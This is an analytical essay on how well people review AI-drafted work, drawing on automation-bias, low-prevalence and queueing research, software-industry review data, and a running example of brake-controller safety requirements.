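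The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the variable system detected 82% of the automation's failures, while those with the constant system detected only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Volunteers who had seen the reliability change kept monitoring the system, while the others mostly attended to their other tasks.

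In a second experiment, the volunteers had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They detected failures very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this sense depends on how people divide their attention between competing tasks. Paying less attention to a reliable system is partly sensible, because someone who checks it constantly will neglect something else. An engineer who fits a review of brake requirements around meetings and a delivery deadline is closer to the first experiment than one who has a quiet day and nothing else to read, whose situation is closer to the second.

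Dissanayake and colleagues found hints of the same thing with coding agents. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all the task orders, programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%), so any boost in attention probably didn't last long. In an earlier set of interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

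A model that is consistently right 97% of the time resembles the constant system. Its rare errors also give no visible signal. Missing one feels the same as correctly approving a sound requirement, so the reviewer has no reason to start checking more carefully.

### Automation bias

Automation bias concerns how people use a machine's answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with gauges that were always accurate. Half the students also had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the students knew it was not perfect.

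The aid failed to mention some events that were visible on the gauges. Students who had the aid responded to only 59% of these events, while students who had only the gauges responded to 97%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time. Skitka and colleagues called the failures to respond errors of omission and the cases of following wrong advice errors of commission. This is stronger evidence than the experiments on AI-generated code because the comparison group shows that people with a mostly reliable aid did worse when it failed than people with no aid.

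Here *omission* means the reviewer's mistake rather than the gap in the document, though the two often go together. An engineer commits an error of commission by accepting 500 milliseconds because the model wrote it, and an error of omission by not thinking about frozen sensors because the model's output didn't include them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, cites a systematic review that also found errors of commission in clinical decision support. How the system presented its advice and how much effort users put into verifying it both affected the result.

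Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives some reasons why language models might make this worse. Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves have to understand it first, or the change won't work. Programmers who review an AI's change that has already passed its tests can accept it without understanding it, and they get no sign that they haven't understood it. Spinellis also argues that a second person can often catch human mistakes by thinking differently from the author, whereas a model produces the most probable text, so its mistakes tend to look plausible. These arguments are based on psychology and how the models work, not on an experiment. They fit the results of Kaufman and Murali, whose programmers were as confident about wrong assertions as about right ones.

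Explanations from the model do not reliably help reviewers. Kaufman and Murali added comments in plain English to some of the assertions and found no overall benefit. Inaccurate or vague comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and raised programmers' average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it by making the answer easy to verify. For the brake requirements, a reference to the exact line of the specification that contains the time limit would probably help, but a fluent paragraph about why 500 milliseconds is appropriate would probably do harm.

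Experienced engineers who know about these effects cannot count on avoiding them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings cast doubt on Spinellis's closing advice to try to be even more vigilant.

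Expertise still helps reviewers recognize defects. The advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more defects than the beginners, presumably because they had a better idea of what could go wrong. An expert who looks at the right line is more likely to see the problem, but may be no more likely to look there. Feedback also seemed to help, at least briefly. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, though they may simply have become more familiar with the tasks. One participant began to suspect a trap in the questions. Whether a company can sustain that suspicion by planting errors is a separate question.

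### Eye-tracking evidence that reviewers look longer

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations spent more time on code that they believed an AI wrote. This is some evidence against the explanation that people simply trust AI too much, because in that case they ought to spend less time on such code.

Each participant reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Labels in some files said that a fictional AI tool had written particular pieces of code, but people had written all of it. Other participants saw the same pieces without labels, so any difference came from what the reviewers believed about the author and not from the code.

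The researchers measured the total length of fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, to see how long reviewers spent looking at each piece of code. Reviewers fixated for about 5 seconds longer on one labelled piece of six lines, where the average was 15 seconds, and 15 seconds longer on a more complex piece of 25 lines, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for very short pieces. The researchers also measured the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of these jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but were no more thorough.

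That conclusion may underrate the reviewers, since someone can think hard about a line without moving their eyes differently. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it.

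But the eye-tracking study did not score which faults participants found, so the extra seconds may or may not have helped them detect more. The researchers put faults into the files to make the reviews realistic and told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

The study also provides little evidence about complacency, because each session lasted only an hour and reviewers never saw a long run of reliable AI output. Many participants already distrusted language models. People could easily look harder at AI work at first and then relax after months in which it was nearly always right, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers relaxed after only about 20 minutes.

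In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, and the other 12 said they changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors from it and to concentrate on style and readability. Such a reviewer could spend longer on the brake requirements but use the extra time to improve the wording rather than check the logic.

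Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague. This suggests that the label may not matter very much. If so, telling reviewers that a machine wrote the draft won't protect them from its errors, and some of what people call automation bias is a more general difficulty in reasoning past an answer they have already been given.

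### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when there is seldom anything to find, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task similar to airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

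Wolfe and colleagues (2007) examined why people miss more targets when targets are rare in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. People became less willing to say that a target was there, though they were no worse at telling a picture with a target from one without. Several attempts to make them more willing failed.

The effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Because cancer is rare in screening, the extra cases hardly changed how often the radiologists saw cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

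Reading requirements is slower than scanning pictures and involves more reasoning, so these percentages won't apply directly, though the same mechanism could well be at work. An engineer who has passed 200 sound requirements has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and so is more likely to attribute anything slightly odd to their own misunderstanding.

This also affects how to read the experiments on AI-generated work, in which errors were common. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong, as were 4 of the 18 drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues. A third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had silent defects. By contrast, only 3% of the brake requirements are wrong. If reviewers find fewer than half of the errors when errors are common, they may find a smaller share when errors are rare, unless the higher stakes make them more careful.

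### From 30 errors to 3

Suppose the brake company switches to a better language model that makes 3 errors in 1,000 requirements instead of 30, and the same engineers review the draft with the same skill. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, gives an idea of how the detection rate might change.

The theory assumes that each requirement arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct requirements and another, centred higher, for wrong ones. The curves overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and mark everything above it. The engineers' original detection rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 3% imply that the centres of the curves are 2.41 standard deviations apart and the threshold is 1.88 standard deviations above the centre for correct requirements.

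When errors become rarer, more of the suspicious-looking requirements are in fact correct. A reviewer who wants to keep the combined cost of misses and false alarms as low as possible should therefore raise the threshold. If the cost of each kind of mistake stays the same, the increase is

ln(new odds ÷ old odds) ÷ distance between the curves

where the odds are the number of correct requirements for every wrong one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The odds go from about 32 to about 332, so the threshold rises by 2.33 ÷ 2.41, or 0.97 standard deviations. The detection rate then falls to 33%, and the false alarm rate to 0.2%.

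| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements | 30 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 33% |
| Errors found | 21 | 1 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 2 |
| False alarms | 29 | 2 |

The engineers' detection rate has fallen by more than half, but the car is safer because only 2 wrong requirements reach the programmers instead of 9. The calculation doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or distracted. People usually adjust their thresholds less than the theory prescribes, which would leave the detection rate above 33%, but complacency could push it lower.

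In this example, fewer errors would get through with the better model even if the engineers stopped reading altogether, because 3 is still fewer than 9. With a smaller improvement, the result would depend on how far the detection rate fell. If the new model made 20 errors instead of 30, a fall from 70% to 55% would cancel the whole benefit, because 45% of 20 is also 9.

Companies with excellent reviewers lose the most when attention falls. If the engineers had originally caught 95% of the 30 errors, they would have missed about 1.5. If they caught only 33% of the 3 errors from a better model, they would miss 2, leaving the company slightly worse off after paying for the upgrade.

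The detection rate also depends on which kinds of errors remain. Suppose the better model gets nearly all the numbers right, and its 3 errors are 1 incorrect requirement and 2 omissions. If the engineers still catch 80% of incorrect requirements and 50% of omissions, their average detection rate falls from 70% to 60%. They are paying as much attention as before, but a larger share of the errors are omissions, which they find harder to catch.

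This gives the company with the better model a weaker argument for TD1 under ISO 26262, because the TD rating ignores how many errors the tool makes. The company will also struggle to measure the share of errors its engineers catch, because with only 3 errors in the draft, a single lucky catch raises that share by 33 percentage points.

The reduction in misses also depends on the amount of work staying the same. If the company has the better model draft 10,000 requirements, the draft will contain 30 errors again. At a detection rate of 33%, the engineers will miss 20 of them, more than twice as many as they missed with the earlier model.

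## When output outgrows the time to review it

Ten times as many requirements take ten times as long to read. Review capacity is the amount of work that qualified reviewers can check at the prescribed depth in a given time. If a full check takes 6 minutes per requirement, the brake company needs 100 hours to review 1,000 requirements. Its three engineers divide the requirements between them and can each spend 20 hours a week on review, for a total of 60 hours. If the company wants to release a new set every week, they have only 3.6 minutes for each requirement.

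Reviewers could keep up more easily when engineers wrote the requirements themselves, because writing a good requirement usually takes longer than checking one. Reviewers don't read any faster now that a language model can draft the whole set in a morning.

The 100 hours is also an underestimate, because someone has to settle each of the 50 cases where the engineers marked a requirement as wrong. At half an hour each, that adds 25 hours, more than half of it spent on the 29 requirements that were marked by mistake.

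With only 60 hours, the engineers could rush through all 1,000 requirements, or check 600 properly and leave 400 unread. Suppose they find 70% of the errors when they spend the full 6 minutes on each requirement. If they pick the 600 at random, those will contain about 18 of the 30 errors, and the engineers will catch about 13, or 42% of the total. Rushing is better only if they can still find more than 42% of the errors in 3.6 minutes per requirement. The company doesn't know whether they can, but it will probably have them rush anyway, because then every requirement gets a signature, while leaving 400 unread would make the shortage of time obvious.

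### Waiting times at high load

Hiring enough engineers to supply exactly 100 hours a week wouldn't solve the problem, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for a rush on Thursday. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much delay this causes. For one reviewer and jobs that arrive at random, the average time from a job's arrival to the end of its review is

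review time + review time × load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + V) ÷ 2

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work needs. V measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). It is 0 if every review takes equally long, and 1 if the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If reviews take an hour on average, the formula gives these results:

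| Load | Review times vary (V = 1) | Every review takes exactly one hour (V = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 95% | 20 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours | 50.5 hours |

These are hours of reviewing time. If an engineer reviews for 20 hours a week, a 95% load leaves one idle hour a week, and a one-hour job takes a full week to come back. At 80%, the engineer has four idle hours, which a manager may be tempted to fill, but the job comes back in about a day and a quarter.

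Three engineers sharing one queue would do somewhat better than this, but work that arrives in bursts before deadlines would make the delays worse. With 60 hours of review time a week, the brake company has a load of 167%, and the backlog keeps growing. To keep the load at 80%, it would need 125 hours a week, which means seven engineers instead of three.

### The "Queue and AI" model

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply this formula to teams that review AI drafts. Their model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative. In one example, people take an average of one hour to do a task by hand and half an hour to review an AI draft, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that gets past the reviewer and creates extra work later. Including that extra work, an AI-drafted task takes 0.85 hours of human time on average.

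The AI route is faster on average, but it can lengthen the queue because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait before work starts of 33 minutes for the manual route and 42 minutes for the AI route. The AI route has the shorter wait only when tasks arrive often enough to keep a manual team busy more than about 76% of the time.

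AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing the drafts and repairing missed errors takes less human time than doing the work by hand, however fast the model writes. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that AI appears to take less human time than it does if missed errors go to customers or another department, because the team's own figures don't include the repairs. A brake supplier could easily underestimate this time, since its reviewers may never hear about a fault that a carmaker finds two years later.

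The model also explains why a busy reviewer might reasonably decide not to check some drafts at all. The reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the chance that it contains an error. Careful checking reduces that chance, quickly at first and then more slowly, but everything else in the queue has to wait. Checking is worthwhile only if the estimated chance of an error is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of an hour of reviewer time ÷ (checking skill × cost of a missed error)

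Checking skill is the rate at which checking reduces risk. The main drawback of spending time on one draft is the delay to other work, which grows as the queue gets longer. A reviewer who follows this rule passes any draft whose risk is below the threshold without checking it, and checks each of the others only until its remaining risk falls to the threshold.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of drafts per hour. The threshold is 10.6% when most drafts look moderately risky and 32.9% when high-risk drafts are more common. A draft with a 50% chance of containing an error would get 46 minutes of checking under the lower threshold but only 13 under the higher one, after which it would still have a 33% chance of being wrong.

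The threshold rises because risky drafts take more time to check and cause more repairs. In this example, the average wait increases from 45 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes. Each minute of review now delays more work, so the reviewer spends less time on a draft of any given risk. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that volume and risk often rise together, as in end-of-quarter reporting, which strengthens the effect.

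In this example, a missed error is only as bad as delaying one task by four hours, so an engineer who estimated that each brake requirement had a 3% chance of being wrong would check none of them under either threshold. But a missed error in a brake controller could kill someone, so the threshold should be close to zero, and the company should check everything and accept the delay.

The engineers may not experience the consequences that way, though. If they finish late, someone complains this week, but an omission they miss may not be discovered for years. They may therefore act as if the threshold were high, even when the company officially puts safety first. The rule also depends on the reviewer noticing signs of risk, and the requirement that omits the frozen sensor looks ordinary.

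### Evidence from software companies

Most of the field evidence comes from software development, where companies keep detailed records of each pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the main program. The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), used records from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, to compare how firms changed after adopting AI tools at different times. Jellyfish supplied the data but did not review the scientific content.

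The November version of Chen and Stratton's study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted AI coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Reviewers took 58.5% longer once they had started and left 38.6% more comments per change. Completed work items rose by only 13.7%, a result Chen and Stratton consider borderline. In their August version, which used a somewhat different sample, they had found no statistically significant increase.

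Reviewers at these firms seem to have worked harder in response. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, and they found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams would end up rubber-stamping code, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still has reservations, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and bug reports don't measure outages.

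The extra review labour probably prevented much longer delays. If a reviewer was busy 70% of the time, 35.7% more work would raise the load to 95%. By the formula above, the average time to complete a one-hour review, including the wait, would then rise from 3.3 hours to 20. The firms' actual loads are unknown, but their approval times rose by far less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a single software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

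The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. Some changes need no comment, so approving without one isn't necessarily careless, but it is hard to believe that the need for comments fell that much while the changes were getting larger.

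The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. A brake company can take little comfort from this figure, because developers won't reverse a change because of an omission nobody has noticed.

Scale may explain most of the difference between the two studies. A firm with a third more pull requests can move some programmers to review, but a firm with three times as many may not have enough people who understand the code. Woodruff notes that 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code. That knowledge takes time to acquire, so a company can't simply hire extra reviewers the week before a release. The brake company would have the same difficulty finding four more engineers who know its sensors and hydraulics.

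The most relevant survey fits this picture. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, 58% said they understood the intent of that code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think they have too few human reviewers.

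Usage data that vendors collect through their own products shows larger changes. NetForemost, a software company, cites a 2026 report in which Faros, an analytics vendor, tracked 22,000 developers. Where AI adoption was high, the median review time rose by 441%, and 31% more pull requests went through with no human review. The 31% is a relative increase, so we can't tell from it how common unreviewed changes were before. These figures show the same direction of change as the independent studies but are weak evidence of its size.

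### Who bears the cost of review

The person who prompts the model saves time, but usually leaves more work for somebody else. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents wanted changes of limited size, with a reason for each, evidence that someone had tested them beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Most of their objections were not to AI itself. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them, extra work that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

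They also describe a study in which Afroz and colleagues interviewed open-source developers, surveyed 229 of them and analysed 294 projects. As AI-generated contributions increased, projects took measures to protect their reviewers. Projects accepted work from one-time contributors at a rate 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of the burden therefore seems to fall on newcomers, including those who did careful work.

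The burden can be less visible inside companies. Scientific American mentions research from Berkeley in which engineers ended up helping co-workers who had used AI to build incomplete software. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. The rule is probably a sensible precaution, but it gives the extra work to the people with the least time to spare.

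The brake company can shift some of the review work back to the engineer who prompts the model. Before submitting each requirement, the engineer could attach the relevant line of the system specification and the related hazard. If this takes the engineer 2 minutes per requirement and saves the reviewer 2, the total labour is unchanged, but the reviewers need 67 hours instead of 100. They would still have to check that the reference is correct and that no other line of the specification applies.

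### Limits on size, speed and submissions

Limits on reading speed are much older than AI. Fagan's *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), which described the formal inspections introduced at IBM, listed expected rates of progress in lines of code per hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk analysed programs from a training method in which developers review their own work. They found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after allowing for differences in developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. Both publications concern work written by people, and their rates don't convert into brake requirements per hour.

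The brake company could set its own limit of ten requirements an hour, since each check takes 6 minutes. The engineers could then no longer sign 1,000 requirements in 60 hours, but they could still leave a page open while they answered email. A record of 6 minutes would therefore show only that they had time to do the check.

Developers have more need to limit the size of each review now that AI produces larger changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Size limits also make review times more similar, which shortens the queue. In the table above, making every review take exactly an hour cuts the average time at 95% load from 20 hours to 10.5, although the reviewer does the same amount of work.

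But small batches can separate related requirements. One engineer might review the requirement for a lost sensor signal while another reviews the one for implausible speed readings, and each might assume that the other's batch covers a frozen sensor. The company could reduce this risk by keeping all the requirements for one function in the same batch, even if some batches then exceed the limit.

A limit on submissions applies before work joins the queue. At ten requirements an hour, 60 hours of review is enough for 600 requirements a week, or 480 if the company wants to keep the load at 80%. At 480 a week, the set of 1,000 would take just over two weeks. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code and having authors review their own code before they pass it on. But the company would give up much of the speed it adopted the model for. To stay under the limit, it might also leave out requirements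 it needs or combine three into one long sentence, so the limit has to apply to the amount of checking as well as the number of items.

### Triage

A company can sort the work by risk and concentrate on the riskiest part instead of reading less of everything. For code, Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* suggests considering how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights or databases should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. CodeRabbit releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review, but it tracks the defects each engineer introduces and sends an engineer's work back to human reviewers if their record is poor.

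This is a reasonable way to run a business whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to fix. The brake company has less freedom, because ISO 26262 requires it to verify every software safety requirement. It can use triage to decide how thoroughly to check each one, but it can't skip any. If it gives 500 high-risk requirements the full 6 minutes, it has 10 hours left for the other 500, or 1.2 minutes each, which is barely enough time for an engineer to open the specification.

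Triage works only as well as the risk rating. Suppose the company ignores the rule, rates 400 requirements as low risk and leaves them unread. If the rating is good and only 4 of the 30 errors are among those 400, the engineers see the other 26 and catch about 18 of them at their usual rate of 70%. The company misses 12 errors, compared with 9 if it had time to review everything properly. Some companies would accept three more missed errors to save 40 hours.

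Now suppose the person who rates the requirements judges risk by how complicated they look. Incorrect requirements often contain numbers and conditions, so 15 of the 20 go into the high-risk group. Incomplete requirements tend to look simple because part of them is missing, so only 2 of the 10 go into that group. At their usual detection rates of 80% and 50%, the engineers find 12 incorrect requirements and 1 incomplete one. The company misses 17 errors, about as many as if it had chosen the 600 at random. Those 17 include 9 of the 10 incomplete requirements, whereas a random choice would have missed about 7.

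The company would have trouble discovering this, since nobody reads the requirements in the low-risk group. The review records might even look better, because the engineers find more errors per hour. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, so bad ratings are probably not rare.

Asking the language model to rate the risk of its own requirements would probably make things worse. If it left out the case of a frozen sensor when it wrote a requirement, it is unlikely to rate that requirement as risky. Rating requirements by the consequences of an error is safer than rating them by how likely an error is. Engineers could take these ratings from the hazard analysis before the model drafts anything, and fully check every requirement that could affect braking force, however simple it looks. But in a brake controller that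 may be most of the requirements, and the ratings will still be too low wherever the hazard analysis has missed a hazard.

Random checks in the low-risk group are a useful protection. Fully reviewing 40 of the 400 each week takes the engineers 4 hours, and over several weeks they will learn roughly how many errors they are letting through. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest random inspection because people who know the threshold can aim just below it. An engineer in a hurry could do the same by describing a change as minor.

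### Making unreviewed work wait

The simplest control is a rule that nobody uses a requirement until an engineer has fully checked it. The rule has to cover programming as well as the final release. If programmers start from unreviewed drafts to save time, reviewers will be under pressure to approve whatever is already in the code.

The rule keeps each check thorough but doesn't give the engineers more time. If the model keeps producing 1,000 requirements a week and the engineers check 600, the backlog grows by 400 a week. After ten weeks it contains 4,000 requirements, which is nearly seven weeks of work. Some of them will be out of date by the time anyone reads them, because the design will have changed. The company therefore also needs to limit submissions, or the queue will fill with work that somebody has to check twice.

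A growing backlog at least shows managers how much review capacity they lack, whereas rushed reviews hide the shortage. Managers can then pay for more reviewers, ask for fewer requirements or move the release date. They can also weaken the review rule, and will have a strong incentive to do so. In a simulation by Woodruff, Chen and Stratton, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. An executive who sees those figures will want faster approvals, and a company can get them immediately by letting more work through unchecked.

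He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, to set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly as well as for output, and to monitor the code that people no longer read. Deciding in advance is important because on the day before a release, almost any requirement can seem safe to release without review. The brake company could write down that only a named manager outside the project may release unreviewed requirements, and that an engineer must still review them within a week. Each exception then takes extra work, and if the company makes exceptions every week, it doesn't have the review capacity assumed in its safety case.

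## Arranging the review so that people think for themselves

An engineer who has the full 6 minutes for a requirement can spend all of them on what the language model wrote without considering what it should have written. Whether this happens depends partly on what the engineer does before opening the draft and what they have to fill in on the review form afterwards.

### Siddique's model of AI-first review

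Siddique calculates how the order of work might affect a hazard analysis. The measure is coverage, the share of all the real safety issues that end up in the finished analysis. Usually the AI writes a list of hazards, and an engineer reads it and adds whatever is missing. Siddique argues that four effects reduce what the engineer adds, and gives each a value:

- The AI's list sets the categories in which the engineer thinks, which leaves only 80% of the missing hazards within reach.
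- Checking the listed hazards has a clear end and searching for unlisted ones doesn't, so the engineer puts 70% of the effort into checking and 30% into searching.
- An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI left out starts to doubt it, and keeps only 70% of such findings.
- Managers who see the AI finish in minutes shorten the schedule, so the engineer gets 60% of the usual time.

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.10, so the engineer keeps a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Suppose the AI finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer, working alone, would find 85%. Coverage is then

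AI's share + share the AI missed × remaining ability × engineer's usual share

or 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, which is 68%. The engineer would have done better without the AI.

Siddique compares this with three other arrangements. In one, the AI handles only formatting, templates and cross-references to standards. In another, three engineers and the AI each analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst merges the results. In the last, one engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps in it.

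| Arrangement | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| One engineer analyses, AI formats | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then merge | 88% |
| One engineer analyses, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The 90% is the engineer's 85% plus the AI's contribution. The AI could find 65% of the remaining hazards, but Siddique assumes that the engineer's list leads it to miss 30% of those, and that the engineer accepts only 70% of its suggestions.

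### Which conclusions survive

Siddique's values are illustrative, not measured, and the formula assumes that half the search effort finds half the hazards. Obvious hazards usually come to mind early, so an engineer who puts in 30% of the effort of a full search may well find more than 30% of the hazards it would find. This assumption matters because reduced search effort causes the biggest single drop in the calculation, from 89% to 72%.

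The 88% for separate analyses is less impressive than it looks because it is the figure for three engineers and an AI, compared with one engineer. Under the same formula, three engineers without the AI would cover 87.8%, and adding the AI raises that to 87.9%. For one engineer and the AI, the formula gives 84%, less than the engineer's 85% alone. That can't be right, since merging a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The error arises because the formula adds a group of hazards that everyone overlooks to the 15% that the engineer already misses.

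The 90% depends on the schedule. Siddique says that managers may also cut the time for an engineer who works first, but the worked figure leaves this out. Applying the same cut to both arrangements gives a different picture:

| | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| One engineer analyses, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

Having the engineer work before consulting the AI is much better than AI-first review if the engineer has enough time, and slightly worse if not. Cutting the engineer's time barely affects AI-first review because nearly all of its coverage comes from the AI.

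The ranking also depends on how many hazards the AI finds. If it found 90% instead of 65%, and the engineer had full time, AI-first review would cover 91% of the hazards, and having the engineer work first would cover 92%. By Siddique's formula, the AI has to find at least 84% before AI-first review by one engineer matches the same engineer working alone. (The paper prints 74%, which doesn't follow from its own values.) Current models may exceed 84% for familiar systems, but a company can't easily show that for a new design without a reference answer.

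When people review an AI's draft under conditions roughly like these, the result is about as complete as the draft. An engineer who has enough time to work before seeing the AI's answer does at least as well as they would alone, as long as they don't then drop good findings. Both conclusions hold for a wide range of values.

The calculation covers only omissions, not false entries, and it assumes that reviewers keep every correct hazard the AI lists. It applies to the brake controller's incomplete requirements but not to its incorrect ones.

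We have little evidence from real safety work to compare with the calculation. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that proposes hazards for engineers to check only after they have reviewed a description of the system and its requirements. On a small manufacturing example, the tool produced better hazards than an ordinary chatbot and required less effort from experts than a traditional workshop, but the result was less complete than what experts produced by themselves. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, propose validation practices and training for engineers who use these models, but say that researchers still need to find out how well such measures work.

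### Writing down an answer first

A reviewer can get some of the benefit of working first by writing down what the draft should contain before opening it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on 150 members of the public, who read witness statements and rated how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave a verdict that contradicted the statements in one of three cases. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the verdict were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

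The advantage mostly disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's verdict. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group at the same step. Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict, and most of those who went wrong chose the middle rating. Similarly, an engineer who expected 50 milliseconds and then reads 500 might decide there is probably a reason for the difference and let it pass.

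So the written answer has to stay on record, and any mismatch has to be checked against something firmer than the reviewer's second thoughts. For a time limit, that can be the relevant line in the specification. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about the 90% in Siddique's table, which assumes that engineers keep everything they found.

A more recent trial found no overall benefit from having doctors assess a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources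 alone.

This contradicts Siddique less than it might seem to. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians who followed it usually gained. In Siddique's example, the AI is worse than the engineer. Whether people should think first therefore depends on who is more likely to be right, and in a safety review the important cases are those where the AI is wrong. In 8% of the cases where physicians worked first, their score for the diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI.

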